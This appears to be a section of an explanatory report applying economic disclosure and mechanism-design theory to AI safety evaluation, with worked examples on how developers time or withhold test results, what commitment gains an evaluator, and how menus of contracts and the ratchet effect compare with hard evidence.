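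When evidence carries a date, there is only one equilibrium. The sender discloses good evidence immediately, since waiting can't make it look newer. It withholds bad evidence until disclosure no longer lowers the receiver's belief. Suppose a system alternates between safe and unsafe, staying in each state for a year on average, and the developer waits two years on average for a test result. If the assessor initially thinks the two states equally likely, the developer withholds a bad result for nearly 14 months. By then, an assessor who sees the result gives the system a 45 per cent chance of being safe, the same as if the developer had stayed silent.

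This equilibrium satisfies what Kolb and Zhou, following the two earlier papers, call the Minimum Principle. At every moment, the receiver's belief after silence is the lowest that any disclosure strategy could produce. Dye's model has the same property. If half the developers have results and hide any below a cutoff *t*, the receiver's belief after silence is (1 + t²)/(2(1 + t)), which is smallest at the equilibrium cutoff of 0.41.

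If evidence is undated, the sender may hold back good evidence to make it look more recent. Suppose the bad state is permanent, so that bad evidence is never worth showing. Let λ be the rate at which good systems turn bad, *r* the sender's discount rate and *p* the receiver's initial belief that the system is good. If the receiver expects immediate disclosure, a sender who waits for a short time ε loses about (1 − p)ε, because the receiver's belief is about *p* rather than 1 during that time. But the sender's evidence then looks newer by ε from the time it is shown, which is worth about λε/(λ + r). The sender gains by waiting if *p* is greater than r/(λ + r).

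Kolb and Zhou construct an equilibrium with up to three phases:

- **Stockpiling.** The sender shows nothing. The receiver expects this, so silence tells it nothing about the evidence.
- **Purging.** The sender releases good evidence at random, at a rate that doesn't depend on the evidence's age. The rate eventually rises without limit, until no old evidence remains.
- **Transparency.** The sender discloses new good evidence as soon as it arrives.

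If λ and *r* are equal, all three phases occur when *p* is above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, purging starts immediately, and at 0.5 or below the sender is transparent from the beginning.

Purging has to be gradual. If every sender released its evidence on the same day, the receiver would know that much of it was old. A sender could then wait a moment longer and pass its evidence off as new. Kolb and Zhou find another equilibrium in which senders release the oldest evidence first, but it reaches transparency no sooner than this one, and takes longer when *p* is high.

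When a bad state can improve, the sender also delays disclosing bad news because the evidence is undated. The sender can't prove that a bad result is old, so showing it lowers the receiver's belief at once. The delay may exceed any given length if the sender is impatient enough. In one equilibrium, senders release bad evidence in bursts, far enough apart for the evidence to age. If the receiver assumes that any unexpected bad result is fresh, a very impatient sender may never disclose one.

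Senders gain nothing on average from these delays, and would gain nothing from commitment, because the receiver's beliefs are right on average under any strategy it correctly anticipates. The receiver loses because it gets less information and gets it later. Requiring verifiable dates on test results would therefore help an assessor in these equilibria without hurting developers on average, if dating the results is free.

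### Evidence that passes through several hands

An evaluator may also see only what a chain of people chose to pass on. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026), each agent receives one new signal and possibly some from the previous agent, then chooses which to pass to the next. Each wants the next agent to be optimistic, as a manager might when telling new workers that effort pays off.

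As messages become more likely to get through, agents disclose less. When almost every message gets through, they pass on only the most favourable kind of signal, in equilibria that satisfy either of two conditions excluding implausible beliefs. This reverses Dye's result, in which a sender who is more likely to have evidence reveals more. The results differ because a sender in Dye's model has only one result and nothing left to hide after showing it, whereas in Antić and Pei's model each good signal suggests that somebody left out another run of bad ones. Those runs are longer when messages rarely get lost, so only a very good signal is worth passing on. A safety record passed through several teams may therefore be more selective when little gets lost between them.

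### Repeated requirements

The receivers in these dynamic models form estimates rather than set requirements, and news affects a developer differently when the evaluator sets a requirement. Suppose a developer with *v* = 0.55 has proved that *v* is in [1/2, 1] and faces a requirement of 1/2. If public news then moves the evaluator's belief from uniform to a density of 2*v*, the requirement rises to 0.58 and the developer shelves its system. If the evaluator only formed an estimate, the developer could respond to unwelcome news with proof, but here it would still keep nothing if it proved *v*.

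The developer's conduct can also change the evaluator's belief. If every developer is silent and faces a requirement of 1/2, those that release reveal that *v* is at least 1/2, and those that shelve reveal that it is lower. In a second round, the evaluator would want to require less of those that shelved, which gives some developers a reason to shelve in the first round. This is a form of the ratchet effect. With the halving partition and a steady prior, every developer releases, and the evaluator learns nothing from the release that the developer's message had not already proved. The evaluator can therefore set the same requirement in the next round and has no reason to raise it.

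## What would the evaluator gain if it could commit?

Before it sees any evidence, an evaluator that can commit announces how it will respond to each possible disclosure, and it must then keep to that announcement. Economists call the announced schedule of responses a mechanism. If developers respond as the evaluator hopes, commitment can't leave it worse off, because it could announce the same responses it would give in its best equilibrium without commitment. It gains only from a promise or threat that it would later prefer to drop, such as leniency towards developers that disclose bad results or heavy requirements for those that disclose nothing.

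### Why an assessor gains nothing

Take the version of Dye's model in which safety is uniform on [0, 1] and a developer has test results with probability *q*. Suppose the assessor can commit to a rating *s* for silence and to a rating for every result. A developer can always hide its results, so it won't show any that would earn less than *s*. The assessor therefore does best by rating results above *s* at their true value and giving everyone else *s*. Its expected loss is

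L(s) = (1 − q)[1/12 + (s − 1/2)²] + qs³/3.

The first term comes from developers without results and the second from those with results below *s*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

qs² + 2(1 − q)s − (1 − q) = 0,

which is the same equation that fixed the cutoff when the assessor couldn't commit. At q = 1/2, the rating for silence is 0.41 and the expected loss 0.057 in both cases.

Commitment may still change what developers disclose. An evaluator that can commit can get them to hand over bad results by promising a rating of 0.41 whatever they show. But it has to ignore those results to keep the promise, so it gains nothing from seeing them.

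Hart and colleagues prove this for a whole class of disclosure problems, under three main conditions:

- Every type can reveal all its evidence. If A can pass for B by hiding some evidence, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C.
- Every type prefers a higher rating.
- Whatever the evaluator believes about the type, its expected payoff rises with the rating up to a single peak and falls after that.

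If the payoffs are also smooth, all truth-leaning equilibria (those in which developers slightly prefer to tell the whole truth) have the same outcome as the evaluator's best mechanism.

The proof uses the fact that, in a truth-leaning equilibrium, a type that hides evidence passes only for types that deserve a higher rating than it does. Suppose a developer that deserves 0.2 passes for one that deserves 0.5. A committed evaluator could get the weaker developer to reveal its evidence only by rating it at least as high as the stronger one. But the evaluator wants to separate them so that it can rate the weaker one lower. The best it can do is give both the same rating, as it already does in equilibrium.

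Hart and colleagues show that commitment can help the evaluator when those being evaluated want different things. In their example, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have a rejection letter and are worth 30. Those without evidence want as much pay as possible, but those with a rejection letter want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45 and is off by 15 for each professor. With commitment, the dean can promise 30 to professors who show a rejection letter and 70 to those who show nothing. Both salaries are 20 away from what professors with a rejection letter want, so they are willing to show it. The dean now pays them what they are worth and overpays the others by 10. The dean has to commit to this because, once a professor shows nothing, the dean would rather pay 60 than 70.

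The theorem also bears on rules that forbid an evaluator to hold silence against a developer. Hart and colleagues discuss the American right to remain silent, under which judges and juries may not draw adverse inferences from a defendant's refusal to give information. Such a rule is a form of commitment, and they conclude that it can't improve on the equilibrium in their setting. In the example above, suppose a rule made the assessor give every silent developer 0.5, the correct average for those that really have no results. Its expected loss would rise from 0.057 to 0.063, because more developers with bad results would hide behind the rule. (A court may have other reasons for such a rule, which the model leaves out.)

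### Approval decisions and competing developers

Glazer and Rubinstein obtained the first result of this kind in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) and *A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion* (2006). They found that the best rule the evaluator could commit to is also an equilibrium outcome without commitment. In their model, the evaluator can only accept or reject, and the informed side always wants acceptance. The model allows almost any evidence structure, including ones that prevent the informed side from showing all its evidence. Sher's *Credibility and Determinism in a Game of Persuasion* (2011) extended the result to more than two actions, if the evaluator's payoff is a concave function of the informed side's payoff.

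Even when these results hold, the evaluator may not end up in its best equilibrium. For the evaluator who approves systems with an expected safety of at least 0.6, suppose the payoff from approving a system is the system's safety minus 0.6. If every developer proves its safety, the evaluator's average payoff is 0.08, the most it could get by committing. In the equilibrium where 80 per cent of systems win approval, the approved systems' average safety is exactly 0.6, so the evaluator's average payoff is zero.

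Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the analysis to several informed parties. Suppose several developers want the one place in an evaluator's pilot programme, and the evaluator can't charge for it. Each developer has private information about how valuable its participation would be, and may have evidence of it. The paper shows that the evaluator can estimate each developer's value as if facing that developer alone, then give the place to the developer with the highest estimate.

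With Dye's kind of evidence, this leads to a simple rule. Suppose values are uniform on [0, 1], and developer A has evidence half the time and developer B nine times in ten. The evaluator then estimates A's value at 0.41 if A is silent, and B's at 0.24 if B is silent. A gets the place unless B proves a value above 0.41, in which case the place goes to whichever developer proves the higher value. The rule favours A because its silence is weaker evidence of a low value. The evaluator can't do better with any other rule, even if it can commit and choose at random.

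"Robustness" in the paper's subtitle concerns what developers believe about one another. A mechanism is robust in this sense if each developer does best by reporting truthfully and showing all its evidence, whatever the others' types are and whatever they report. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know what developers think about their rivals, and the outcome need not change if they report publicly, one after another. This is stronger than two more familiar requirements:

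- Ex post incentive compatibility means that a developer would not regret being truthful after learning the others' types, provided that the others were truthful too.
- Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that truthfulness is best on average over the others' types, whatever strategies they follow.

The *Supplement to "Mechanisms with Evidence"* gives an example in which the three requirements differ because evidence is involved. Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem shows that the evaluator loses nothing by insisting on the strongest requirement. The theorem does not protect an evaluator whose prior is wrong, because the 0.41 in the pilot programme comes directly from that prior.

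The theorem assumes that developers' types are independent and that each developer cares only about its own type and the evaluator's decision. If types were correlated, the evaluator could use one developer's report to check another's, and a developer's best report would depend on what it expected from its rivals. The theorem also assumes that all types of a given developer are indifferent between the same outcomes, although some types may rank outcomes in exactly the opposite order to others. Ben-Porath and colleagues predict that an evaluator would spend nothing to gain the power to commit when these assumptions hold.

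### What changes with a requirement-setter

An evaluator who sets a requirement violates the assumptions of both theorems. In the earlier example where *v* is 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, the evaluator's expected payoff peaks at a requirement of 0.4 and again at 1, so the single-peak condition fails. Ben-Porath and colleagues' condition on indifference also fails, because a developer with *v* = 0.3 shelves its system whether the requirement is 0.5 or 0.6 and so doesn't care which it is, but a developer with *v* = 0.9 does.

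In the running example, with *v* uniform on [0, 1], the evaluator can get its best committed payoff without committing. With commitment, it could announce that it will demand exactly *v* from a developer that proves *v*, and 1 from any other. Every developer would be willing to disclose, and the evaluator would get 1/2, the whole joint payoff. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium without commitment, and it gives the evaluator the same 1/2. Commitment lets the evaluator choose this equilibrium over one that leaves it with as little as 1/4. If it promises to demand only 99 per cent of whatever a developer proves, each developer with a positive *v* strictly gains by disclosing, so the evaluator gets 0.495 whatever developers had expected of it.

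The same is true if only half the developers, chosen independently of *v*, have evidence. The evaluator's best schedule demands 2/3 after silence and exactly *v* from any developer that proves a lower *v*, which gives the evaluator an average payoff of 1/3. This is also an equilibrium without commitment. Developers with evidence of a *v* below 2/3 show it, while those with a higher *v* stay silent. High values of *v* are therefore more common among silent developers than in the population, and 2/3 is the evaluator's best demand after silence.

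Commitment can have real value, though, when the silent group gives the evaluator two peaks. Suppose there are three kinds of developer:

| Share of developers | v | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | none |
| 20% | 1 | none |
| 40% | 0.8 | can prove v |

An evaluator that could commit would demand 1 after silence and 0.8 from a developer that proves 0.8, which would give it 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. Without commitment, the threat to demand 1 isn't credible. If all the developers that could prove 0.8 did so, only the other two kinds would be silent. Demanding 1 from them would give the evaluator 0.2, and demanding 0.4 would give it 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so it would demand 0.4. Developers with v = 0.8 would foresee this and stay silent too. In equilibrium, enough of them stay silent to make 0.8 the best demand after silence, and the evaluator gets 0.48. Commitment would therefore gain the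 evaluator 0.04 in this example.

### When the developer must invest first

So far *v* has been fixed before the two sides meet. Commitment is worth much more if the developer decides how high *v* will be, for instance by developing cheaper safeguards.

Suppose *v* is 0.4 without investment. The developer can raise it to 1 at a cost of 0.2, and the evaluator can't see whether the developer has invested unless the developer proves *v*. Investment would raise the joint payoff from 0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. But if the developer always ends up revealing *v* and the evaluator demands all of it, investing would leave the developer 0.2 worse off. So the developer doesn't invest, and the evaluator gets 0.4. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

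The evaluator would get 0.8 instead of 0.4 if it could make a binding promise. If it promises to demand only 0.8 from a developer that proves v = 1, the developer's payoff from investing is 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0, the same as from not investing. The developer is then willing to invest, and would strictly prefer to if the promised demand were 0.79. But once the developer has invested, the evaluator would gain another 0.2 by demanding 1, so a promise that isn't binding would not persuade the developer to invest.

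With vague disclosure, a developer that never reveals *v* could keep some of the return on its investment. In one such equilibrium, the developer invests with probability 0.4 and always stays silent, and the evaluator demands 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.

- **The developer** keeps 0.6 with probability 1/3 if it has invested, an average of 0.2, which just covers the cost. If it hasn't invested, it gets zero whichever requirement it faces. It is therefore indifferent about investing.
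- **The evaluator** gets 0.4 for certain by demanding 0.4. If it demands 1, only a developer that has invested releases, so it gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. It is indifferent too.

Some investment now takes place, but the evaluator still gets only 0.4 and the developer still gets nothing. The extra value is lost when the evaluator demands 1 from a developer that can't bear it.

No other equilibrium is better for either side. A developer invests only if it expects to keep something, so every message it sends after investing must sometimes bring the light requirement of 0.4. The evaluator must then be willing to demand 0.4 after each of those messages, so it expects no more than 0.4. The evaluator also gets 0.4 after a message that only developers without the investment send, so it gets exactly 0.4 in every equilibrium. The developer can't do better than zero, because it always has some chance of not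 investing, and it keeps nothing when it doesn't invest.

In this case the evaluator doesn't need evidence, since a fixed requirement of 0.8 for everyone would also lead developers to invest. Evidence becomes useful if some developers can't improve. Suppose half are stuck at 0.4. Under a fixed requirement of 0.8, they shelve their systems and the evaluator gets an average of 0.4. If the evaluator instead promises to demand 0.4 from any developer that proves v = 0.4, and 0.8 from the rest, it gets an average of 0.6.

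The theorems for assessors don't cover this problem because they take the developer's type and evidence as given. They show that commitment doesn't help bring out existing information, but not that the developer will have enough reason to create something worth disclosing.

### Promises with limited force

An evaluator may be able to commit only partially, for example because it faces a penalty for breaking its promise. In the investment example, it would gain 0.2 by demanding 1 instead of the promised 0.8, so any penalty above 0.2 makes the promise credible. With a penalty of 0.1, the lightest requirement it can credibly promise is 0.9, which is too heavy to bring investment, so the penalty has no effect.

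The developer also has to know how large the penalty is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026) studies a principal who offers a contract and may later break it, and who alone knows how tempting that will be. In the main example, a borrower promises interest to an investor and forfeits an asset if it doesn't repay. A borrower whose asset is known to be worth 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50 per cent interest and gets a payoff of 0.25. One whose asset is known to be worth 0.24 can credibly offer only 20 per cent and gets 0.16. If investors can't tell the two apart, both offer 20 per cent and get 0.16, even if almost all borrowers have the larger asset.

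Li's result depends on the intuitive criterion. Suppose both borrowers offered a higher rate that only the one with the larger asset would repay. The borrower with the larger asset could then offer a slightly lower rate. A borrower planning to default doesn't care about the rate and would lose from the smaller investment that a lower rate brings, so investors should conclude that the new offer comes from someone who will repay. The original arrangement is therefore not an equilibrium under this criterion, and the same argument rules out every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default. Li also applies the model to procurement, where an agency pays a statutory penalty if it doesn't pay its supplier as promised. An agency gains nothing from facing a heavy penalty unless suppliers can rule out the lightest one. Li notes that earlier work on repeated relationships, which selects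 equilibria differently, found that private information about commitment does shape contracts.

A promise may bind only some of the time. If the promise in the investment example binds with probability 1/2, the evaluator can promise to demand 0.6 from a developer that proves v = 1. The developer then keeps 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.2, which covers its cost. The evaluator demands 0.6 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.8, the same as under full commitment. A more generous promise achieves the same result at lower probabilities, down to 0.2, where the evaluator has to promise to demand nothing. In each case, the developer must be confident of the probability that the promise binds.

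Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, finds that a principal may do better with partial commitment than with full commitment. The model uses cheap talk, and the principal cares about the worst informative equilibrium rather than the best. Under full commitment, the informed agent may have no reason to prefer one report to another. Its reports can then be almost worthless, so the principal can guarantee itself no more than it would get without communication.

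In Iakovlev's example, the agent's type is low or high, and the agent always wants a higher action between 0 and 1. The principal announces that it will take action 0 after the report "low" and action 1 after "high", but the announcement binds only half the time. Otherwise, the principal does what seems best given the report. If agents use both reports, they must be indifferent between them, so the unbound principal's action after "low" must be exactly 1 higher than its action after "high". This is possible only if the high type always reports "low" and the low type always reports "high". An evaluator can therefore get fully informative, though inverted, reports this way, but in the example it takes the wrong action whenever the announcement binds. Iakovlev's optimal mechanism chooses the announced actions and the probability of being bound to limit such losses. It uses the announced rule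 for most decisions and discretion for a few.

This is much less necessary when developers have hard evidence, because the evaluator can rule out bad equilibria just by committing to demand 99 per cent of whatever a developer proves.

### Committing to when evidence is due

An evaluator may also want to commit to a testing schedule. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies a principal who must make a yes-or-no decision after two periods. The right decision depends on a condition that may change between the periods, but the agent always wants a yes. The agent can run a test in either period, at a cost to both sides. It can hide the result but not falsify it. The principal commits in advance to when it will ask for tests and how it will use the results.

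If the agent had no interest in the decision, the principal would request tests on a schedule that didn't depend on earlier results. With an interested agent, such a schedule can fail, because the agent may run tests that nobody asked for and report only the good results. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that in these cases the principal should be more likely to ask for another test after a favourable report, because an agent who has reported a good result won't volunteer later bad news, while one who has reported a bad result will volunteer an improvement.

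The main application is the American waiting list for liver transplants, which gives priority to sicker patients. Transplant centres must update the scores of the most critically ill patients every seven days, while for others the interval can be as long as a year. Centres may also send updates earlier. According to records, they promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and tend to wait until the deadline to report those that lower it.

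The optimal schedule may depend on the principal promising to ignore any test result that arrives in a period when it didn't ask for one. If the agent loses nothing by testing, the principal has no other way to avoid unrequested tests. An evaluator that cannot commit would find it hard to keep this promise when the result is genuine.

### Revealing only to a party that has committed

In all these cases the evaluator makes its commitment to everyone. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, consider parties that can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on what others have committed to do. They have in mind computer agents that can read each other's programs, and say that systems at the time could not do this.

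In their example, one country doesn't know whether another's army is strong or weak, and offers to divide a disputed territory. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little to satisfy a strong opponent, which then goes to war. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. It therefore keeps them out, and war can follow even though proof was available. With conditional disclosure, the second country admits inspectors only if the first has committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. A developer has a similar problem if the evidence that its system is safe would also reveal how to attack it.

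DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The parties can therefore always avoid waste, but many outcomes remain possible. In the running example, a developer could reveal *v* only to an evaluator that had committed to demand half of it. Every system would then be released, and each side would average 1/4. The two sides could also divide the 1/2 in other ways. Some of these divisions leave the evaluator with less than the 1/4 it gets in its worst disclosure equilibrium, because a developer that can commit can also threaten to shelve a system it would otherwise release.

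## How does disclosure compare with a menu of contracts?

An evaluator can also learn a developer's type without seeing any evidence, by offering several contracts and observing which one the developer chooses. Economists call this screening and the list of contracts a menu. Screening works only if different types prefer different contracts, and the evaluator has to give something up to make them do so.

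In their classic paper *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) study a regulator that can't see a monopolist's costs. The regulator asks the firm to report its costs and sets the firm's price and subsidy based on the report. It chooses the policy that is best for consumers and the firm together, provided that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting. Since each report leads to one price and one subsidy, making a report amounts to choosing a contract from a menu.

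### A menu for two types of developer

The evaluator in the running example welcomes every release. Suppose instead that it expects some harm from a release, and that it offers contracts, each of which sets the scope of the release, *q*, and the burden of safeguards, *t*. A developer of type θ gets θq − t if it accepts a contract, or zero if it refuses them all. One developer in three is strong, with θ = 2, and the rest are weak, with θ = 1. The evaluator gets t − q²/2, where q²/2 is the harm, which grows faster than the scope.

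If the evaluator knew θ, it would set q = θ and demand a burden of θ², the full value of the release to the developer. A strong developer would get scope 2 with burden 4, written (2, 4), and a weak one would get (1, 1). The evaluator would earn 2 from a strong developer and 0.5 from a weak one, an average of 1.0. It earns the same average if every developer discloses its type.

Without evidence, the evaluator can't use these two contracts together. A strong developer keeps nothing under (2, 4) but would keep 2 − 1 = 1 under (1, 1), so both types would take (1, 1). To prevent this, the evaluator has to leave the strong developer as much as it could get by posing as weak. If the weak contract has scope *w* and burden *w*, posing as weak is worth 2w − w = w. The strong contract must therefore be (2, 4 − w), and the evaluator's average is

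(1/3)(2 − w) + (2/3)(w − w²/2),

which is largest at w = 1/2.

| Contracts on offer | Strong developer keeps | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0.67 |
| (2, 3) and (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| (2, 3.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The best menu gives the evaluator 0.25 less than full disclosure does. Two thirds of that shortfall goes to the strong developers, who keep 0.5 each as information rent. The other third is lost to both sides, because weak developers release at only half their efficient scope. The evaluator accepts this distortion because a smaller contract for weak developers is less tempting to strong ones. It has no reason to distort the strong developers' contract, since there are no stronger developers for it to tempt.

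With more than two types, a developer's rent is a sum over the steps from its own type down to the weakest. Each step adds the difference in θ between the two adjacent types times the scope of the weaker type's contract. Reducing the scope of one contract therefore lowers the rent of every stronger type. If strong developers are common enough, the evaluator reduces the scope of the weak type's contract to zero. In the example, this happens once strong developers make up half of all developers.

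The evaluator must also honour the contract after the developer has chosen it. A developer that takes (2, 3.5) has revealed that it is strong, and the evaluator would then like to demand 4. When a developer takes (0.5, 0.5), both sides could gain by agreeing on a wider release. If developers expected either change, they would choose differently. An ordinary enforceable contract rules out the first change, but the evaluator must turn down the second even when the developer would welcome it.

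A menu of contracts can separate developers only if they rank the contracts differently. A strong developer takes the larger contract because it values scope more. If two developers differed only in how dangerous their systems were, and neither bore any of the harm, they would rank every contract the same way and no menu could separate them, though test results might. A menu could reveal danger only if danger affected the developer's own payoff, for example through liability.

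A menu does not help in the running example either. The evaluator could offer a lighter requirement for approving part of a release, but its best menu is still the single requirement of 1/2.

### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

A government that pays a developer to bring a system up to a safety standard faces a related problem. It can see what the work cost, but not whether the cost was high because the work was hard or because the developer made little effort. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) introduced the standard model. In it, a firm's cost equals its innate cost minus what it saves through effort, and the regulator sees only the resulting cost.

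The simplest contracts, at opposite extremes, are a fixed price and cost reimbursement. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps everything it saves, so it makes the efficient effort to cut costs, but a supplier with low innate costs keeps a large rent. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer pays exactly what the work cost, so the supplier has no rent and no reason to save. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) summarises the two-contract menu in Laffont and Tirole's 1993 textbook, in which low-cost firms choose the fixed price and high-cost firms choose a contract whose payment follows their costs. According to Oxera, the British approach is based on a version with a continuum of contracts.

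Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, asked how much a buyer loses by offering only a fixed price or full reimbursement. Suppose a supplier's innate cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 14, and reducing it by *y* takes effort worth y²/4. The efficient reduction is 2, which takes effort worth 1. If the fixed price is 10, a supplier with innate cost *x* who accepts it keeps 10 − (x − 2) − 1 = 11 − x. Suppliers with innate costs below 11 therefore take the fixed price, and the others take reimbursement and make no reduction. Compared with reimbursing everyone, the buyer saves an average of 0.5 on a quarter of suppliers, or 0.125 overall. The best possible menu, which has a different contract for each innate cost up to 12, saves 0.167. The two-contract menu thus achieves three quarters of the best menu's saving, and Rogerson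 showed that it always achieves at least that share when costs are uniformly distributed.

The simple pair can do much worse when costs are not uniformly distributed. In *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington assume that high innate costs are more likely than low ones. If the range of costs is also wide, the pair can capture less than 20 per cent of the gain. To attract enough suppliers, the buyer has to set a fixed price so high that low-cost suppliers keep most of the benefit. Chu and Sappington replace the fixed price with a lump sum plus a set fraction of costs, and keep full reimbursement as the alternative. This menu captures at least 73 per cent of the gain for every distribution in the family they study. In the example above, the best fraction is one third and the buyer saves 0.148.

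Another argument for the simple pair is that a buyer may not know how hard suppliers find it to cut costs. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, shows that the pair then minimises the largest expected payment the buyer could face. Other schemes sometimes do equally well by this standard, but any that does better than the pair in some cases does worse in others.

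### Disclosure before the menu

An evaluator can combine a menu with evidence. In the two-type example, suppose weak developers can prove that they are weak, and the evaluator chooses its menu after seeing who has disclosed. If no one discloses, the evaluator offers the menu that gives it 0.75. If every weak developer discloses, the evaluator can infer that the silent ones are strong, and it gets 1.0. Weak developers get zero in both cases, so both are equilibria, and so is any outcome in which only some of them disclose. As in the running example, the evaluator can always ignore the evidence, so it never gets less than 0.75.

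Strong developers lose when weak ones disclose. If half the weak developers disclose, strong and weak are equally common among those that stay silent, and the evaluator offers silent developers only (2, 4). The strong developers lose their rent of 0.5, and the silent weak developers shelve their systems. The evaluator's average rises to 0.83. With only two types, no developer can gain from being allowed to disclose, because no message groups strong developers with a larger share of weak ones than when everyone stays silent. Developers could gain in the running example because of brackets, which need more than two types.

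A developer may also gain by telling the evaluator about types of developer the evaluator has overlooked. An evaluator that thought every developer was strong would offer only (2, 4), which leaves a strong developer nothing. Once it learns that most developers are weak, it offers the best menu above, and strong developers keep 0.5. Francetich and Schipper find that high-cost suppliers always want to alert a buyer that has not thought of them, because the buyer would not otherwise serve them. When there are three cost levels and the buyer has overlooked only the highest, the two lower-cost types also gain from the alert. With more types, lower-cost suppliers may lose, because the buyer may focus on high-cost suppliers and stop offering a contract that suits a lower-cost one.

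### The same menu twice

A developer's choice of contract this year reveals information the evaluator can use next year. Suppose the two-type example lasts for two equal periods, with the same θ in both. An evaluator that can commit promises to offer the best menu in both periods, whatever it learns from the first choice, and gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Laffont and Tirole explain in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988) that a regulator in this position does best by committing not to use the information the firm has revealed.

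An evaluator that can bind itself for only one period at a time will use the information. A developer that reveals itself as strong will face (2, 4) in the second period and keep nothing. If it takes the weak contract first, the evaluator will think it weak and offer it (1, 1), and it will keep 1. The evaluator therefore has to pay the strong developer that 1 in advance, on top of the usual 0.5, which brings the burden in its first contract down from 3.5 to 2.5. The evaluator then averages

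(1/3)(0.5) + (2/3)(0.375) = 0.42

in the first period and 1.0 in the second, or 1.42 in total.

Strong developers do better when the evaluator cannot commit, since they keep 1.5 over the two periods instead of 1.0. Only the evaluator does worse, and the joint payoff still rises from 1.83 to 1.92 because weak developers get their full scope in the second period.

Now suppose the second period counts δ times as much as the first, perhaps because it is longer. The advance payment is then δ, so the strong contract has a net burden of 3.5 − δ. Scope 2 is worth 2 to a weak developer, which is more than this burden if δ is above 1.5. This way of separating the types then fails, because the weak developer gains by taking the strong contract and leaving when the evaluator demands 4 in the second period.

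The evaluator can keep weak developers from choosing the strong contract by making it too big for them to want. At δ = 2, it can offer (2.33, 2.33) and (0.33, 0.33). A weak developer gains nothing from the first contract, while a strong one keeps 2.33, just enough to make it willing to reveal itself. But the strong contract's scope is then wider than is efficient, and the evaluator loses 0.39 on each strong developer in the first period. It may do better by offering everybody (1, 1) and learning nothing at first.

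| Weight of second period (δ) | With commitment | Types separate at once | Everybody takes (1, 1) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.75 |

At δ = 3, an evaluator without commitment can do slightly better than either extreme. If it designs the contracts so that one strong developer in six reveals itself and the other five take the weak contract, it gets 2.76. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) proves more generally that a principal that can't fully commit to outcomes can still get its best achievable result by asking the agent for its type, and that telling the truth will be one of the agent's best choices. The agent may still lie some of the time, which keeps the principal from learning enough to take everything later.

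When the principal cannot fully commit, the mechanism itself can limit what the principal learns (Doval and Skreta, 2022). The agent reports to a device that passes on only a coarser message, so the agent can be truthful without revealing everything to the principal. For an AI developer, the device might be an auditor that sees everything and gives the evaluator only a grade. *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment* (Tangerås and Gick, 2023) lists Doval and Skreta's work among the methods for such problems.

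### Why finer types make the ratchet worse

The reluctance to look strong early on is the ratchet effect. Managers in planned economies had long known that a good year brought a higher target when Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) modelled the effect in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. In their model, a central planner sets a reward scheme for a firm with high or low productivity. The planner revises the scheme after seeing the firm's output and can't commit in advance to how. It may start with a scheme that would be a mistake in a single period, because that scheme induces the firm to reveal its productivity. Freixas and colleagues expect the bonus per unit of output to be higher than in a one-period scheme.

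Laffont and Tirole prove that with a continuum of types, no first-period scheme, however generous, leads every type to reveal itself. A firm that passes for a slightly less efficient neighbour earns a second-period rent. To deter this, the scheme must reduce the firm's first-period payoff by at least δ for each unit of efficiency it hides. But then the same firm could gain by passing for a slightly *more* efficient neighbour, because its first-period payoff rises in that direction and it can avoid a later loss by quitting when the regulator's demands become too heavy.

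The result is similar with a large finite number of types. Separation may still be possible, but as the types get closer together it requires more extreme contracts, like the oversized (2.33, 2.33) above. If the whole range of types is also narrow, the regulator either sets a single target for nearly every firm or has to use a very complicated arrangement in which firms far apart in that range still choose the same cost. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a repeated relationship without commitment allows only weak incentives.

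A regulator may be unable to commit simply because one administration can't bind the next. In one story, garment workers at Levi's hid finished stock so they wouldn't look too productive. A developer might similarly hide a cheap safeguard until the regulator has set its requirements.

A developer's type may change between releases, which weakens the effect. If θ were drawn afresh each period, an evaluator that could commit at the outset would need to distort contracts only in the first period, since the developer would have no private information about the second when it signed. Laffont and Tirole find that if θ changes only slightly, a single target for everyone still does better than any scheme that separates the types. But they report that Baron and Besanko (1987) found separation feasible when a regulator has to treat the firm fairly in the second period.

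Hard evidence avoids the problem in the two-type example. If every weak developer proves its type at the start, the evaluator gets 1.0 in each period, or 2.0 in total, which is more than the 1.5 it could get from a menu with full commitment. A strong developer can't pass as weak by choosing the contract meant for weak developers, so the evaluator doesn't have to pay it in advance.

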